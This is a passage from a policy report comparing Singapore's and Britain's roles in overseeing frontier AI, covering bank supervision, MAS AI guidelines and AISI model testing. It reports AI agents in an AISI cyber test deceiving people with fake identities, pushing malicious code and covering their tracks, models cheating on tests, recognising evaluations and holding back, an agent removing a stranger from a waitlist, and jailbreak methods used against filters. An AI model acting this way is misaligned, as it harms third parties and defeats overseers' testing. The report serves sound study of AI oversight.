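The United States never adopted the standards for its own companies, which must follow the rules of an American board. Since 2007 it has let foreign companies listed there use the standards without reconciling their results to the American rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission spent years considering a switch for domestic companies, but its staff finished their study in 2012 without recommending one. China writes its own standards, which follow London's closely. Frontier developers that list in New York, as Anthropic did in November, report under the American rules.

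A standard-setter can also lose control of its standards to its largest user. In October 2008, as the financial crisis cut the market value of banks' assets, the European Commission pressed the International Accounting Standards Board to let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting the latest losses on them. American rules already allowed this in rare cases. The board changed its standard within days, without its usual consultation. Deutsche Bank then avoided about €845 million of write-downs in one quarter.

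A shared standard does not produce the same results everywhere, either. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) studied the switch to IFRS in 26 countries and found that shares became easier to trade, but only where companies had reasons to be open and the authorities enforced the rules well. If a dozen countries adopted Singapore's test for AI agents, it would probably do the most good in the few that checked the answers.

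### Closing banks in Singapore

American prosecutors say that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. Some of the money passed through private banks in Singapore. On 24 May 2016 MAS announced that it would close one of them, the local arm of the Swiss bank BSI. MAS had not withdrawn a merchant bank's approval since 1984, according to the release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *MAS Directs BSI Bank To Shut Down In Singapore* (2016). It fined the bank S$13.3 million for 41 breaches and referred six managers and staff to the public prosecutor. The bank had taken the client's word and approved transactions with no obvious purpose, over the objections of its own compliance officers.

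Later that year MAS closed the Singapore branch of another Swiss bank, Falcon. By the end of its review it had also fined six other banks, bringing total fines to S$29.1 million, according to Mondo Visione's *Financial Penalties Imposed On Credit Suisse And UOB For 1MDB-Related Transactions* (2017).

These closures show that Singapore will act against a foreign bank, but it acted late. MAS found lapses at BSI in 2011 and serious weaknesses in 2014, but closed the bank only after a third inspection. Falcon had already paid S$300,000 after a 2013 inspection, Out-Law reports. The money that MAS later traced moved between March 2013 and May 2015, according to The Asian Banker, so MAS had inspected both banks before the transfers stopped, and the Malaysian public bore the loss.

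Singapore also gave up less by closing BSI than it might seem. The Swiss regulator had just approved the sale of the whole BSI group to another Swiss bank, EFG, and MAS allowed BSI's Singapore business to move to EFG's local branch.

A second scandal came in 2023, when police uncovered a S$3 billion money-laundering operation, the largest in Singapore's history. In July 2025 MAS imposed penalties of S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions and took action against 18 people who had worked for them. *$3b money laundering case* (Sun and Tan, 2025) reports that eight of the nine had not properly investigated transactions that their own systems had flagged. Bloomberg Law's *UBS, Citi Among Banks Punished in Singapore Laundering Saga* (2025) calls MAS's response its biggest action since it closed BSI.

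This time MAS closed no bank, and the penalties came to less than 1% of the money involved. Credit Suisse and the local bank UOB, which had paid penalties of S$0.7 million and S$0.9 million over 1MDB, each paid more than S$5 million in 2025. MAS had found more widespread failures at the banks it closed over 1MDB than at these two, which may explain why it treated them differently. But it has never had to show whether it would withdraw the licence of a bank whose loss would seriously hurt Singapore.

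### Turning away business

Singapore's rule on digital-token firms is better evidence that it will give up business. Some companies had set up in Singapore to sell crypto services only to people in other countries. From 30 June 2025 they needed a licence, and MAS said it would "generally" not grant one, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers*. Allen & Gledhill (2025), a Singapore law firm, notes that they got no transition period. Firms that also served local customers could continue under their existing licences. The rule did not cover tokens used only to access a service or vote on its management.

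The companies had some warning, since Singapore's Parliament passed the underlying law in 2022 (CMS, *Singapore's June 30 Hard Deadline for Crypto Firms Serving Overseas Customers*, 2025). But some were still scrambling to relocate staff and operations in June 2025, and the authorities replied that the companies should have expected the change and prepared for it (Goh, *Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised*, 2025).

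MAS's stated reasons were that these firms carried a higher risk of money laundering and that it could not supervise them effectively if their real activity was elsewhere. Fortune (2025) notes that Singapore also had a reputation to repair after the crypto hedge fund Three Arrows Capital and Terraform Labs collapsed in 2022. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, was also due to assess the country in 2025.

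Singapore concluded that it did not want its name on companies it could not inspect. Its rule probably reduced the risk to Singapore more than the risk to the firms' customers, since the firms could carry on elsewhere. Palau's ship registry takes the opposite approach to the same kind of client.

The second reason is a problem for proposals that Singapore certify frontier AI. A developer that trains its models in Texas and sells them worldwide also does its main work outside Singapore. If MAS cannot supervise a crypto exchange whose customers are in Brazil, a Singaporean AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a certified developer that had no operations in the country.

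### AI rules for banks

MAS is using its authority over financial firms to regulate how they use AI. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft in November 2025. The guidelines cover every financial institution in Singapore and all forms of AI (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms should follow the parts on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027. The rest, which Digital Policy Alert describes as capability requirements and controls over the life of each AI system, follows a year later.

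Suppose a bank wants to use Claude to help decide who gets a loan. Under the November draft, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarises, the bank would first list this use in an inventory of its AI. It would rate the risk by the possible impact, the system's complexity and how far the bank would rely on it. Before launch, it would test the system, check it for unfair outcomes and have people who had not built it review it. Afterwards it would monitor the results, manage changes and have a plan for retiring the system. A small firm using AI only for minor tasks would need little more than a basic policy.

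Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence and carries no fine. But MAS considers compliance when it assesses an institution's risk, and few banks want to explain non-compliance during an inspection.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) holds institutions accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide. A bank that uses Claude must therefore answer for it, even though Anthropic made it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 members in Asian finance, had objected to parts of this, telling MAS that suppliers should answer for whatever they control. It also asked what MAS meant by expecting banks to do "compensatory testing" when a supplier disclosed too little. A bank can test how Claude handles a thousand loan applications, but those tests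 won't show what Anthropic trained the model on or what else it might do.

The guidelines therefore influence developers only through their customers, and this influence is probably weak. If Singapore's financial firms together paid Anthropic a hypothetical $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the company's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. For that money Anthropic would presumably answer questionnaires and write better documentation, but it would not retrain a model or delay a release.

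The banks might strengthen the demand. ASIFMA suggested that suppliers provide certificates and attestations, so that each bank need not test the same model separately. If MAS accepted a particular test, perhaps one from Singapore's AI testing schemes, developers' paying customers would ask for the result. That would complete the fifth step in the case for exporting standards, in which buyers start to care. Other countries' regulators could then accept the same certificate, since many of the banks also operate in those countries.

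Foreign banks' practices could also shape what Singapore accepts. Large banks usually design their AI controls at head office, and the industry group ASIFMA asked the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) to let them rely on those controls. If MAS agrees, a New York bank may meet Singapore's requirements with the controls it already uses at home.

MAS may have changed its transition period in response to industry feedback. The draft proposed a single twelve-month transition, ASIFMA asked MAS to consider a phased one, and the final version gives firms two years for the more technical parts. In March 2026 MAS also published a supporting toolkit that it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other partners, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

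A July paper by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the industry may have more practical effect on safety. It proposes checkpoints that examine and record an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent can take them, and companies have tried them in payments and wealth management, as Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports. If an agent tries to transfer more money than its instructions allow, the checkpoint stops the payment. A bank can install these checkpoints around any model without the developer's help, but they don't prevent an agent from escaping while its developer is testing it in California.

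The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI and will rely on existing ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait and see" approach. But the 2023 Act gives Britain a power that could reach further than Singapore's guidelines. The Treasury can designate companies as critical suppliers to finance, and the financial regulators can then set rules for them and investigate them directly. The committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

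A British designation could in principle cover a frontier developer if enough banks came to depend on its models. The regulators could then ask about outages, security and sudden changes to the model. They would have a weaker case for asking whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because their concern is the stability of banks. The EU has a similar law. Its first list, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models.

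### When the centres were strict

Official duties do not explain the difference between the two cities very well. The law that created the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) gives it the goal of making Singapore an internationally competitive financial centre, and Britain restored a similar objective in 2023. MAS also runs projects to promote the industry. In 2026 it founded an institute to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, starting with AI (MAS, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*, 2026).

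The stakes seem to matter more. Before 2008, London supervised its core business lightly, and the Treasury depended on the tax from it. Singapore's toughest decisions removed two small private banks and a group of crypto firms that had embarrassed it and brought it little benefit beyond jobs. Singapore is also strict with its own large banks, which could not easily leave, and requires them to hold core capital of at least 6.5% of risk-weighted assets, against a Basel minimum of 4.5%. Neither city has often had to choose between its standards and its most valuable foreign clients. When London had to, over HSBC, it offered money and kept most of the rules.

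Both cities also tended to tighten their rules after a public failure. A government can learn this way in finance because it can refund depositors and sell a failed bank's remaining assets. It would be a bad way to learn about an AI system that helps someone release a pathogen, because the government could not reverse the harm in the same way.

### Which conditions exist for frontier AI

Companies do not need a licence to sell access to AI models in Britain or Singapore. Singapore's guidelines work only because the banks that buy this access need a licence to operate. Either country could pass a law requiring AI developers to get one. A large developer might then skip the market, as Apple and Meta have done with some models in Europe. Its absence would hurt Singapore more than the developer.

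Reputation would help keep AI certification rigorous, but less than it does financial supervision. A depositor who picks a bank in Singapore has money at risk and so has good reason to care how well the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises it. Most of the people a bad AI certificate could harm never chose to rely on it. Banks are an exception because MAS holds them responsible for the AI they use from other companies, so they would have reason to avoid a certificate that had proved worthless.

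Financial regulation also depends heavily on support from larger states. MAS closed BSI with the help of the Swiss regulator, which supervised BSI's parent company. No American agency supervises frontier developers the way the Swiss regulator supervises banks. If Singapore found a serious fault in an American model, it could tell the developer, but there might be nobody in Washington whose job was to make the developer fix it.

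The United States can also exclude foreign banks from the dollar system, which international banks can hardly do without. In February 2018 the American Treasury proposed to cut off ABLV, a Latvian bank it accused of laundering money. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that the bank was failing. In the 1MDB case, Goldman Sachs, which had arranged bond sales for the fund, agreed in 2020 to pay more than $2.9 billion to settle cases with the United States and several other countries, well over a hundred times what MAS collected from the eight banks it penalised.

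The US government puts its power behind Singapore's rules against money laundering because it wants them to work. It would do the same for an AI standard it liked. If it disliked a standard, such as a test that delayed the release of an American model, Singapore's only leverage would be access to its own market.

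## What AI testing in Britain and Singapore has changed

Britain has tested frontier models since 2023 without threatening to shut anyone out of its market. Developers voluntarily let its AI Security Institute (AISI) examine their models and can stop at any time. If a middle power can influence developers just by offering a test they find useful, AISI's record should show it. Singapore wants a similar reputation but has mostly tested things other than frontier models.

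### Britain's institute

The British government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Several leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should test their next models before release, but Parliament passed no law to hold them to it.

AISI reports that by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned in half a day in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg still describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026,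 *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

AISI is part of the government's technology department and isn't a regulator. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or answer its questions, and it cannot stop a release.

### How a test before release runs

A test starts with an agreement on what the testers may see, for how long, and what they may publish. The developer then gives AISI a version of the unreleased model. Testers normally use it over a connection to the developer's servers and don't hold the weights. AISI also has broader agreements with some companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

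Government testers can get much deeper access to a model than customers do. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers access to models at several stages of development, versions the public never gets, and internal security information. AISI can also ask a developer to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A model that refuses to write an attack program might still be able to write one, and only a test without the filters would show this.

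Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance. In a cyber test, they put it in a simulated network and ask it to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by breaking into one machine after another. AISI has found that a tight limit on computing power makes a model look weaker, and so perhaps safer, than it is. Other teams try to get past the safeguards, check whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, or see whether it misbehaves when it has the chance.

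Testers then have to check that the result is real. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that ran the test. Asking the models about it didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore uses another model to scan the records and has people read them before it publishes a score. This takes time, and developers usually want to release quickly.

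After testing a model, AISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. Some findings appear in the developer's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, and others on AISI's website. The public doesn't see the rest. Customers may also get a different version from the one AISI tested, because the developer can keep training the model.

### What developers changed

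The best-documented effects are on safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic described several attacks that British and American government testers had found. In one, the testers got past an early filter by inserting text that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content. In another, they encoded harmful requests so that the filter missed them. Anthropic says the second attack led it to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. The same month, OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had responded by making engineering fixes and training its filters further.

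Safeguards seem to have become harder to beat. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safety rules on almost any request. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding one took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about 40 times longer. But the testers still got past every system they tried. Companies also had their own reasons to improve, including attacks by ordinary users, and nobody has shown how much of the gain came from AISI.

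AISI has also tested for behaviour that developers find hard to judge in their own products. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers found no confirmed cases. This result can reassure a developer, but it doesn't identify a problem to fix.

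Leicht expects foreign tests to change developers' conduct only where the change is easy to make, and this evidence mostly supports his view. A company can improve the filter around its model in days or weeks without retraining the model. Such improvements are still useful, because a better filter could stop someone from getting help with a pathogen.

### Shared software and shared tests

AISI's most widely adopted product may be Inspect, a free software toolkit for writing and running AI tests that it released in 2024. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has moved its work to Inspect, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks on it. AISI has added tools for containing AI agents during tests and for reading the records afterwards.

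Inspect spread because researchers needed such a tool and it was free. It makes results easier to reproduce because different teams can run the same test in the same way. But it doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer can use it for every test, get an alarming score and still release the model. Britain has exported a testing tool, much as it exported the regulatory sandbox, but has left others to decide what developers must do about the results.

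An international network of AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China isn't a member. The institutes run joint exercises in which several of them test the same models and compare methods. In a July 2025 exercise, Singapore led the work on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026.

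Joint exercises help small institutes learn. They also show where a test gives different results when different teams run it. But members don't have to act on one another's results, and no developer has to wait for the network before releasing a model.

Britain has made separate agreements with the United States, France, Canada, Australia and Germany. In October 2026 it published the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and it plans to develop them with the industry. This is a step from testing towards writing standards, but it's too recent to judge.

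### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

AISI's most important finding so far came from an experiment that went wrong. In July 2026, to compare a new simulated network with an older one, it ran the same kind of cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in ten of the runs, taking a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

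In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

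Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks they did so to complete the task. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

The incident does some damage to AISI's standing as a tester. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It noticed only on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had also had a warning from an earlier test, which it described on 21 July. A mistake had made that test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside server to try to reach AISI's own systems.

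A testing hub depends on trust, and AISI had let AI agents attack third parties. It probably limited the damage to its reputation by publishing an account of the incident, including its own mistakes, within about a week. A private tester with paying clients would have had more reason to keep quiet. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access, begun to add live monitoring and planned an outside review by METR.

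Mythos 5 had already reached selected American organisations by the time of the test, so the finding came too late to affect that release, but it did make Anthropic investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside AISI's own study of why the agent had behaved this way. Anthropic had also been investigating incidents in its own tests, and admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

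Ticong reports that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, and the next model, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic attributes the drop to changes in training, but it had found the same kind of improvement across its models over time, so it may have been making those changes before AISI reported anything.

### Refusals and late access

The best-known early case of AISI getting late access to a model involves Google DeepMind, the developer with the closest ties to Britain. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the release. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google defended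 itself by saying the version was experimental, although anyone could use it. That December the two sides announced a deeper research partnership, so missing one test had not ended the relationship.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. British officials feared that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

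Ticong asks why Anthropic treated the two models differently, since AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which had also been open only to American organisations. One possible reason is the July incident, after which Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests. That would have been sensible whoever was running them. Less innocently, Anthropic may have been reacting to a tester having embarrassed it five weeks earlier. The American government may also have asked for the delay.

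Later that month, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which makes it more likely that Washington was behind the Mythos 5.1 decision too.

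It reversed the policy within three weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI would keep its early access. Stan reports that when asked whether that would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI then tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

Anthropic went back to AISI after a finding that had made headlines around the world. This gives the hub strategy some support, because it suggests that developers value the test enough to put up with embarrassment. But for about five weeks, AISI's record and skill were not enough to get it access to four important new models.

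### What Singapore tests

Singapore chose an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute. The centre does the technical work, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets policy. The institute lists a S$50 million grant from October 2022 for all the centre's work, including research and training in other kinds of trustworthy technology, and its British counterpart spends more than that in a year.

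Singapore's institute has concentrated on languages that American developers test least. With Japan, it led a joint exercise in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, to check whether models' safeguards worked outside English, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The testers asked the models for help with violent crime, other crime, privacy breaches and intellectual property theft, and also tried to jailbreak them. Singapore has worked with Canada on whether an AI judge scores answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea on whether agents leak data during routine tasks. In late 2024 IMDA also invited more than 50 people from nine countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude.

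This is a sensible choice for a small institute. A Malay speaker who gets past a model's safeguards in Malay has found something the developer might never have looked for. But the testing examines a weakness that developers can tolerate commercially, and the models were already available.

Singapore has done more to build an industry that tests AI applications. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired testing firms with companies already using generative AI. A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed. The lessons went into guides for testing chatbots and, from October 2026, AI agents. The newer guide tells companies to examine each step an agent takes as well as the result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that booked a gym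 class in Australia by finding a weakness in the booking system and removing someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got the class would have passed the agent.

Singapore is also trying to turn its testing methods into an international standard. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The proposal draws on IMDA's guides. If it passes, companies and regulators elsewhere could cite a method that began in Singapore without accepting Singapore's judgment of any product.

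### The accreditation programme

Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. Companies that wanted outside testing had trouble telling which testers were competent, and the AI Verify Foundation saw a chance for Singapore to help set "the standards on good quality testing" (EDB, 2026). The foundation planned to start by the third quarter of the year, and presumably assessed the first firms during that quarter. On 14 October it named the first five, which were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

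To qualify, a firm has to show that it can test competently, has done so before and is financially sound. Accreditation lasts a year and covers particular skills. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation doesn't mean that a firm can test every kind of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* states that firms pay no fees and that the company buying a test remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

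None of this gives Singapore a say over frontier models. Suppose an accredited firm tests a hospital's Claude-based booking assistant and finds that it reveals one patient's appointments to another. The hospital can restrict what the assistant may look up, but it has no more say over how Anthropic trains Claude than Singapore's banks do.

Two of Singapore's activities deal more directly with frontier AI. The Singapore Consensus, published in 2025 and updated in 2026, covers research on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use, but it places no obligations on developers. In June 2026 Singapore made an agreement on frontier testing with Microsoft, which trains its own models and sells OpenAI's. Britain had announced one with Microsoft a month earlier. Singapore's agreement could become important if it gives the country's testers access to models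 before release, but there is no public sign yet that a developer has changed an unreleased model because of it.

| Arrangement | Object of the test | Who has to agree | What a bad result can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, before release | Unreleased frontier models | The developer, and in practice Washington | Safeguards, and possibly the release |
| AISI, open-weight models | Published models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody | What governments know about the risk |
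| International network | Mostly released models | The institutes taking part | Testing methods |
| Singapore's sandbox and accredited firms | Finished applications | The company using the AI | The application |
| Singapore's agreement with Microsoft | Frontier models | Microsoft | Nothing public so far |

Britain has the stronger claim to have influenced frontier developers, while Singapore has the more complete system for certifying the products people use.

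### Access on the developer's terms

A developer can allow a test but limit what the testers see. AISI had full access to the written reasoning of Anthropic's models when it looked for sabotage, but not to GPT-5's. It also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. When a model breaks a rule, its reasoning can sometimes show whether it misunderstood the rule or ignored it, so testers without the reasoning have to guess which happened.

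A tester may also soften its findings about one model because it expects to need access to the next. AISI's detailed report on Mythos 5 is good evidence that it resists this temptation, but it can do so only as long as developers keep giving it access. AISI's own government also had a reason to keep Anthropic happy, because Britain was trying to persuade the company to expand in London the same year.

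AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. It worked with its American counterpart to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and they found it behind the leading American models in cyber capability. AISI has also estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It can test closed models after release, as any customer could, but it can't remove their safeguards.

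Britain's AISI can offer developers knowledge they lack. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of government that know about real attacks and weapons, and it can tell a company privately how an attack on its filters relates to a real danger. This gives developers a reason to keep working with AISI, but it won't help if Washington tells them not to. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test any model sold in Britain, which would give it more leverage over developers but probably provoke Washington.

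### Testers paid by their clients

Taxpayers fund AISI, but Singapore's accredited firms will normally be paid by the companies whose products they test, so a strict firm may lose clients to a lenient one. Classification societies in shipping and credit rating agencies in finance have had the same problem. In a 2011 study, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the third big American rating agency, gained market share, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

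A company that can keep failed tests secret can also hire several testers and disclose only a pass. If five testers would each pass a dangerous agent 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The best evidence on remedies comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory usually chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that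 a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Singapore already decides who is accredited, so it could fairly easily assign the tester, recheck a sample of products itself and publish what each firm missed, as the Paris MoU does for classification societies. It already avoids one conflict of interest by charging the testing firms nothing, so the foundation doesn't lose income when it removes one. Its other protections are weaker. A firm's past work counts towards accreditation, but a good record with clients may only mean that clients liked the results.

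The conflict matters less than it first appears for the tests Singapore has in mind. A hospital that will have to answer for its booking assistant wants to know about the leak before patients find it, so a lenient tester is no use to it. But if the hospital needs a certificate to show a regulator or an insurer, a quick pass is worth more to it than an honest failure. So the more Singapore's certificates come to matter in the market, which is the aim of its export strategy, the more it will need the Gujarat remedies. The American plan for outside auditors will need them too, because developers will hire the auditors themselves.

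### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every test and still misbehave with customers.

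Testers could miss harmful behavior if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a hypothetical model takes a harmful action in 5% of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see the harmful action in 0.2% of runs, or one in 500. A tester who did 43 runs, as many as AISI did with Mythos 5, would have about an 8% chance of seeing it at least once.

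This is the worst case, because a model can consider that something may be a test without believing it. It might also consider this just as often with real customers, and behave the same way in both settings. Souly and colleagues tested directly whether models could tell an evaluation from real use, which is the more important measurement. But AISI has reason to worry about what an agent can work out. In April 2026 it put an agent inside one of its sealed test environments, and the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research schedule.

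AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than any other model they tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would need to know which explanation is right before approving a model based on its good behaviour.

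Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse, because it might do things in a fictional situation that it would refuse to do in a real one. AISI isn't sure how far the agents in the July incident believed that the people they were deceiving were part of a fictional exercise.

A model's ability to recognise a test is mainly a problem for tests of how it chooses to behave. When AISI tries to break a safeguard, it plays the attacker itself, so a filter's failure is real whether or not the model noticed the test. Tests of dangerous knowledge are partly affected, because a model that recognised one could deliberately do badly. In a 2025 AISI trial, one team trained models to do this and another tried to catch them. The second team couldn't reliably tell which models were holding back, but training a model on a single correct example was usually enough to bring out its full ability.

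Testers can also make tests more realistic, or look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for such signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When it suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more. For closed models, outsiders can do much of this work only if the developer lets them train the model or examine its internals, which developers are less likely to allow than ordinary use.

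### What a changed release would look like

No developer appears to have said publicly that a British or Singaporean test made it delay or cancel a release. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public in April 2026, but AISI's published results only supported a decision the company had already made. A test might still have changed a release without the public knowing, since most communication between AISI and developers is confidential.

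The clearest evidence that AISI's testing had an effect would be a dated record of a developer changing its plans. A developer might report in a system card that AISI found a particular danger on a certain date, that it then postponed the launch or limited it to certain customers, and that AISI tested the repaired model before release. The evidence would be stronger if the developer's own tests had missed the problem, because otherwise the developer would probably have made the same change without AISI's help.

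Before anyone runs a test, a developer could also publicly commit to delaying a model's release if the test produced a specified result. If AISI then reported that result and the developer released the model on schedule anyway, outsiders would know that the test had little influence on the decision.

The gaps in AISI's access offer another way to find out whether its early tests make releases safer. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release and did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two of the GPT-6 models. It could now measure how long its testers take to jailbreak each of these models and compare the results with those for similar models it tested before release. If the models it missed are much easier to jailbreak, its early tests probably made releases safer. A small difference would prove little either way, because the comparison covers only a few models and American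 officials had examined some of the ones AISI missed.

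## Do laws made without a frontier developer bind one?

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model only if the developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to examine a model without the developer's consent, and to fine the company or restrict its sales in the EU. Like Britain, the EU hosts no frontier developer's headquarters, so its AI Act is the best test of what outsiders can achieve by law, an approach few other governments have tried.

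### What twenty governments have put in writing

In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues collected rules on general-purpose AI from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Switzerland. They looked at rules on assessing a model's systemic risks, testing it or checking claims about it, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

The researchers included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. They always counted rules on loss of control and on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each provision, they recorded who has the duty and the consequence of ignoring it. They coded a document's legal force separately from the firmness of its wording, because governments often write "must" in unenforceable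 guidance. They also recorded an absence wherever a full search found nothing. The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 absences from 101 documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

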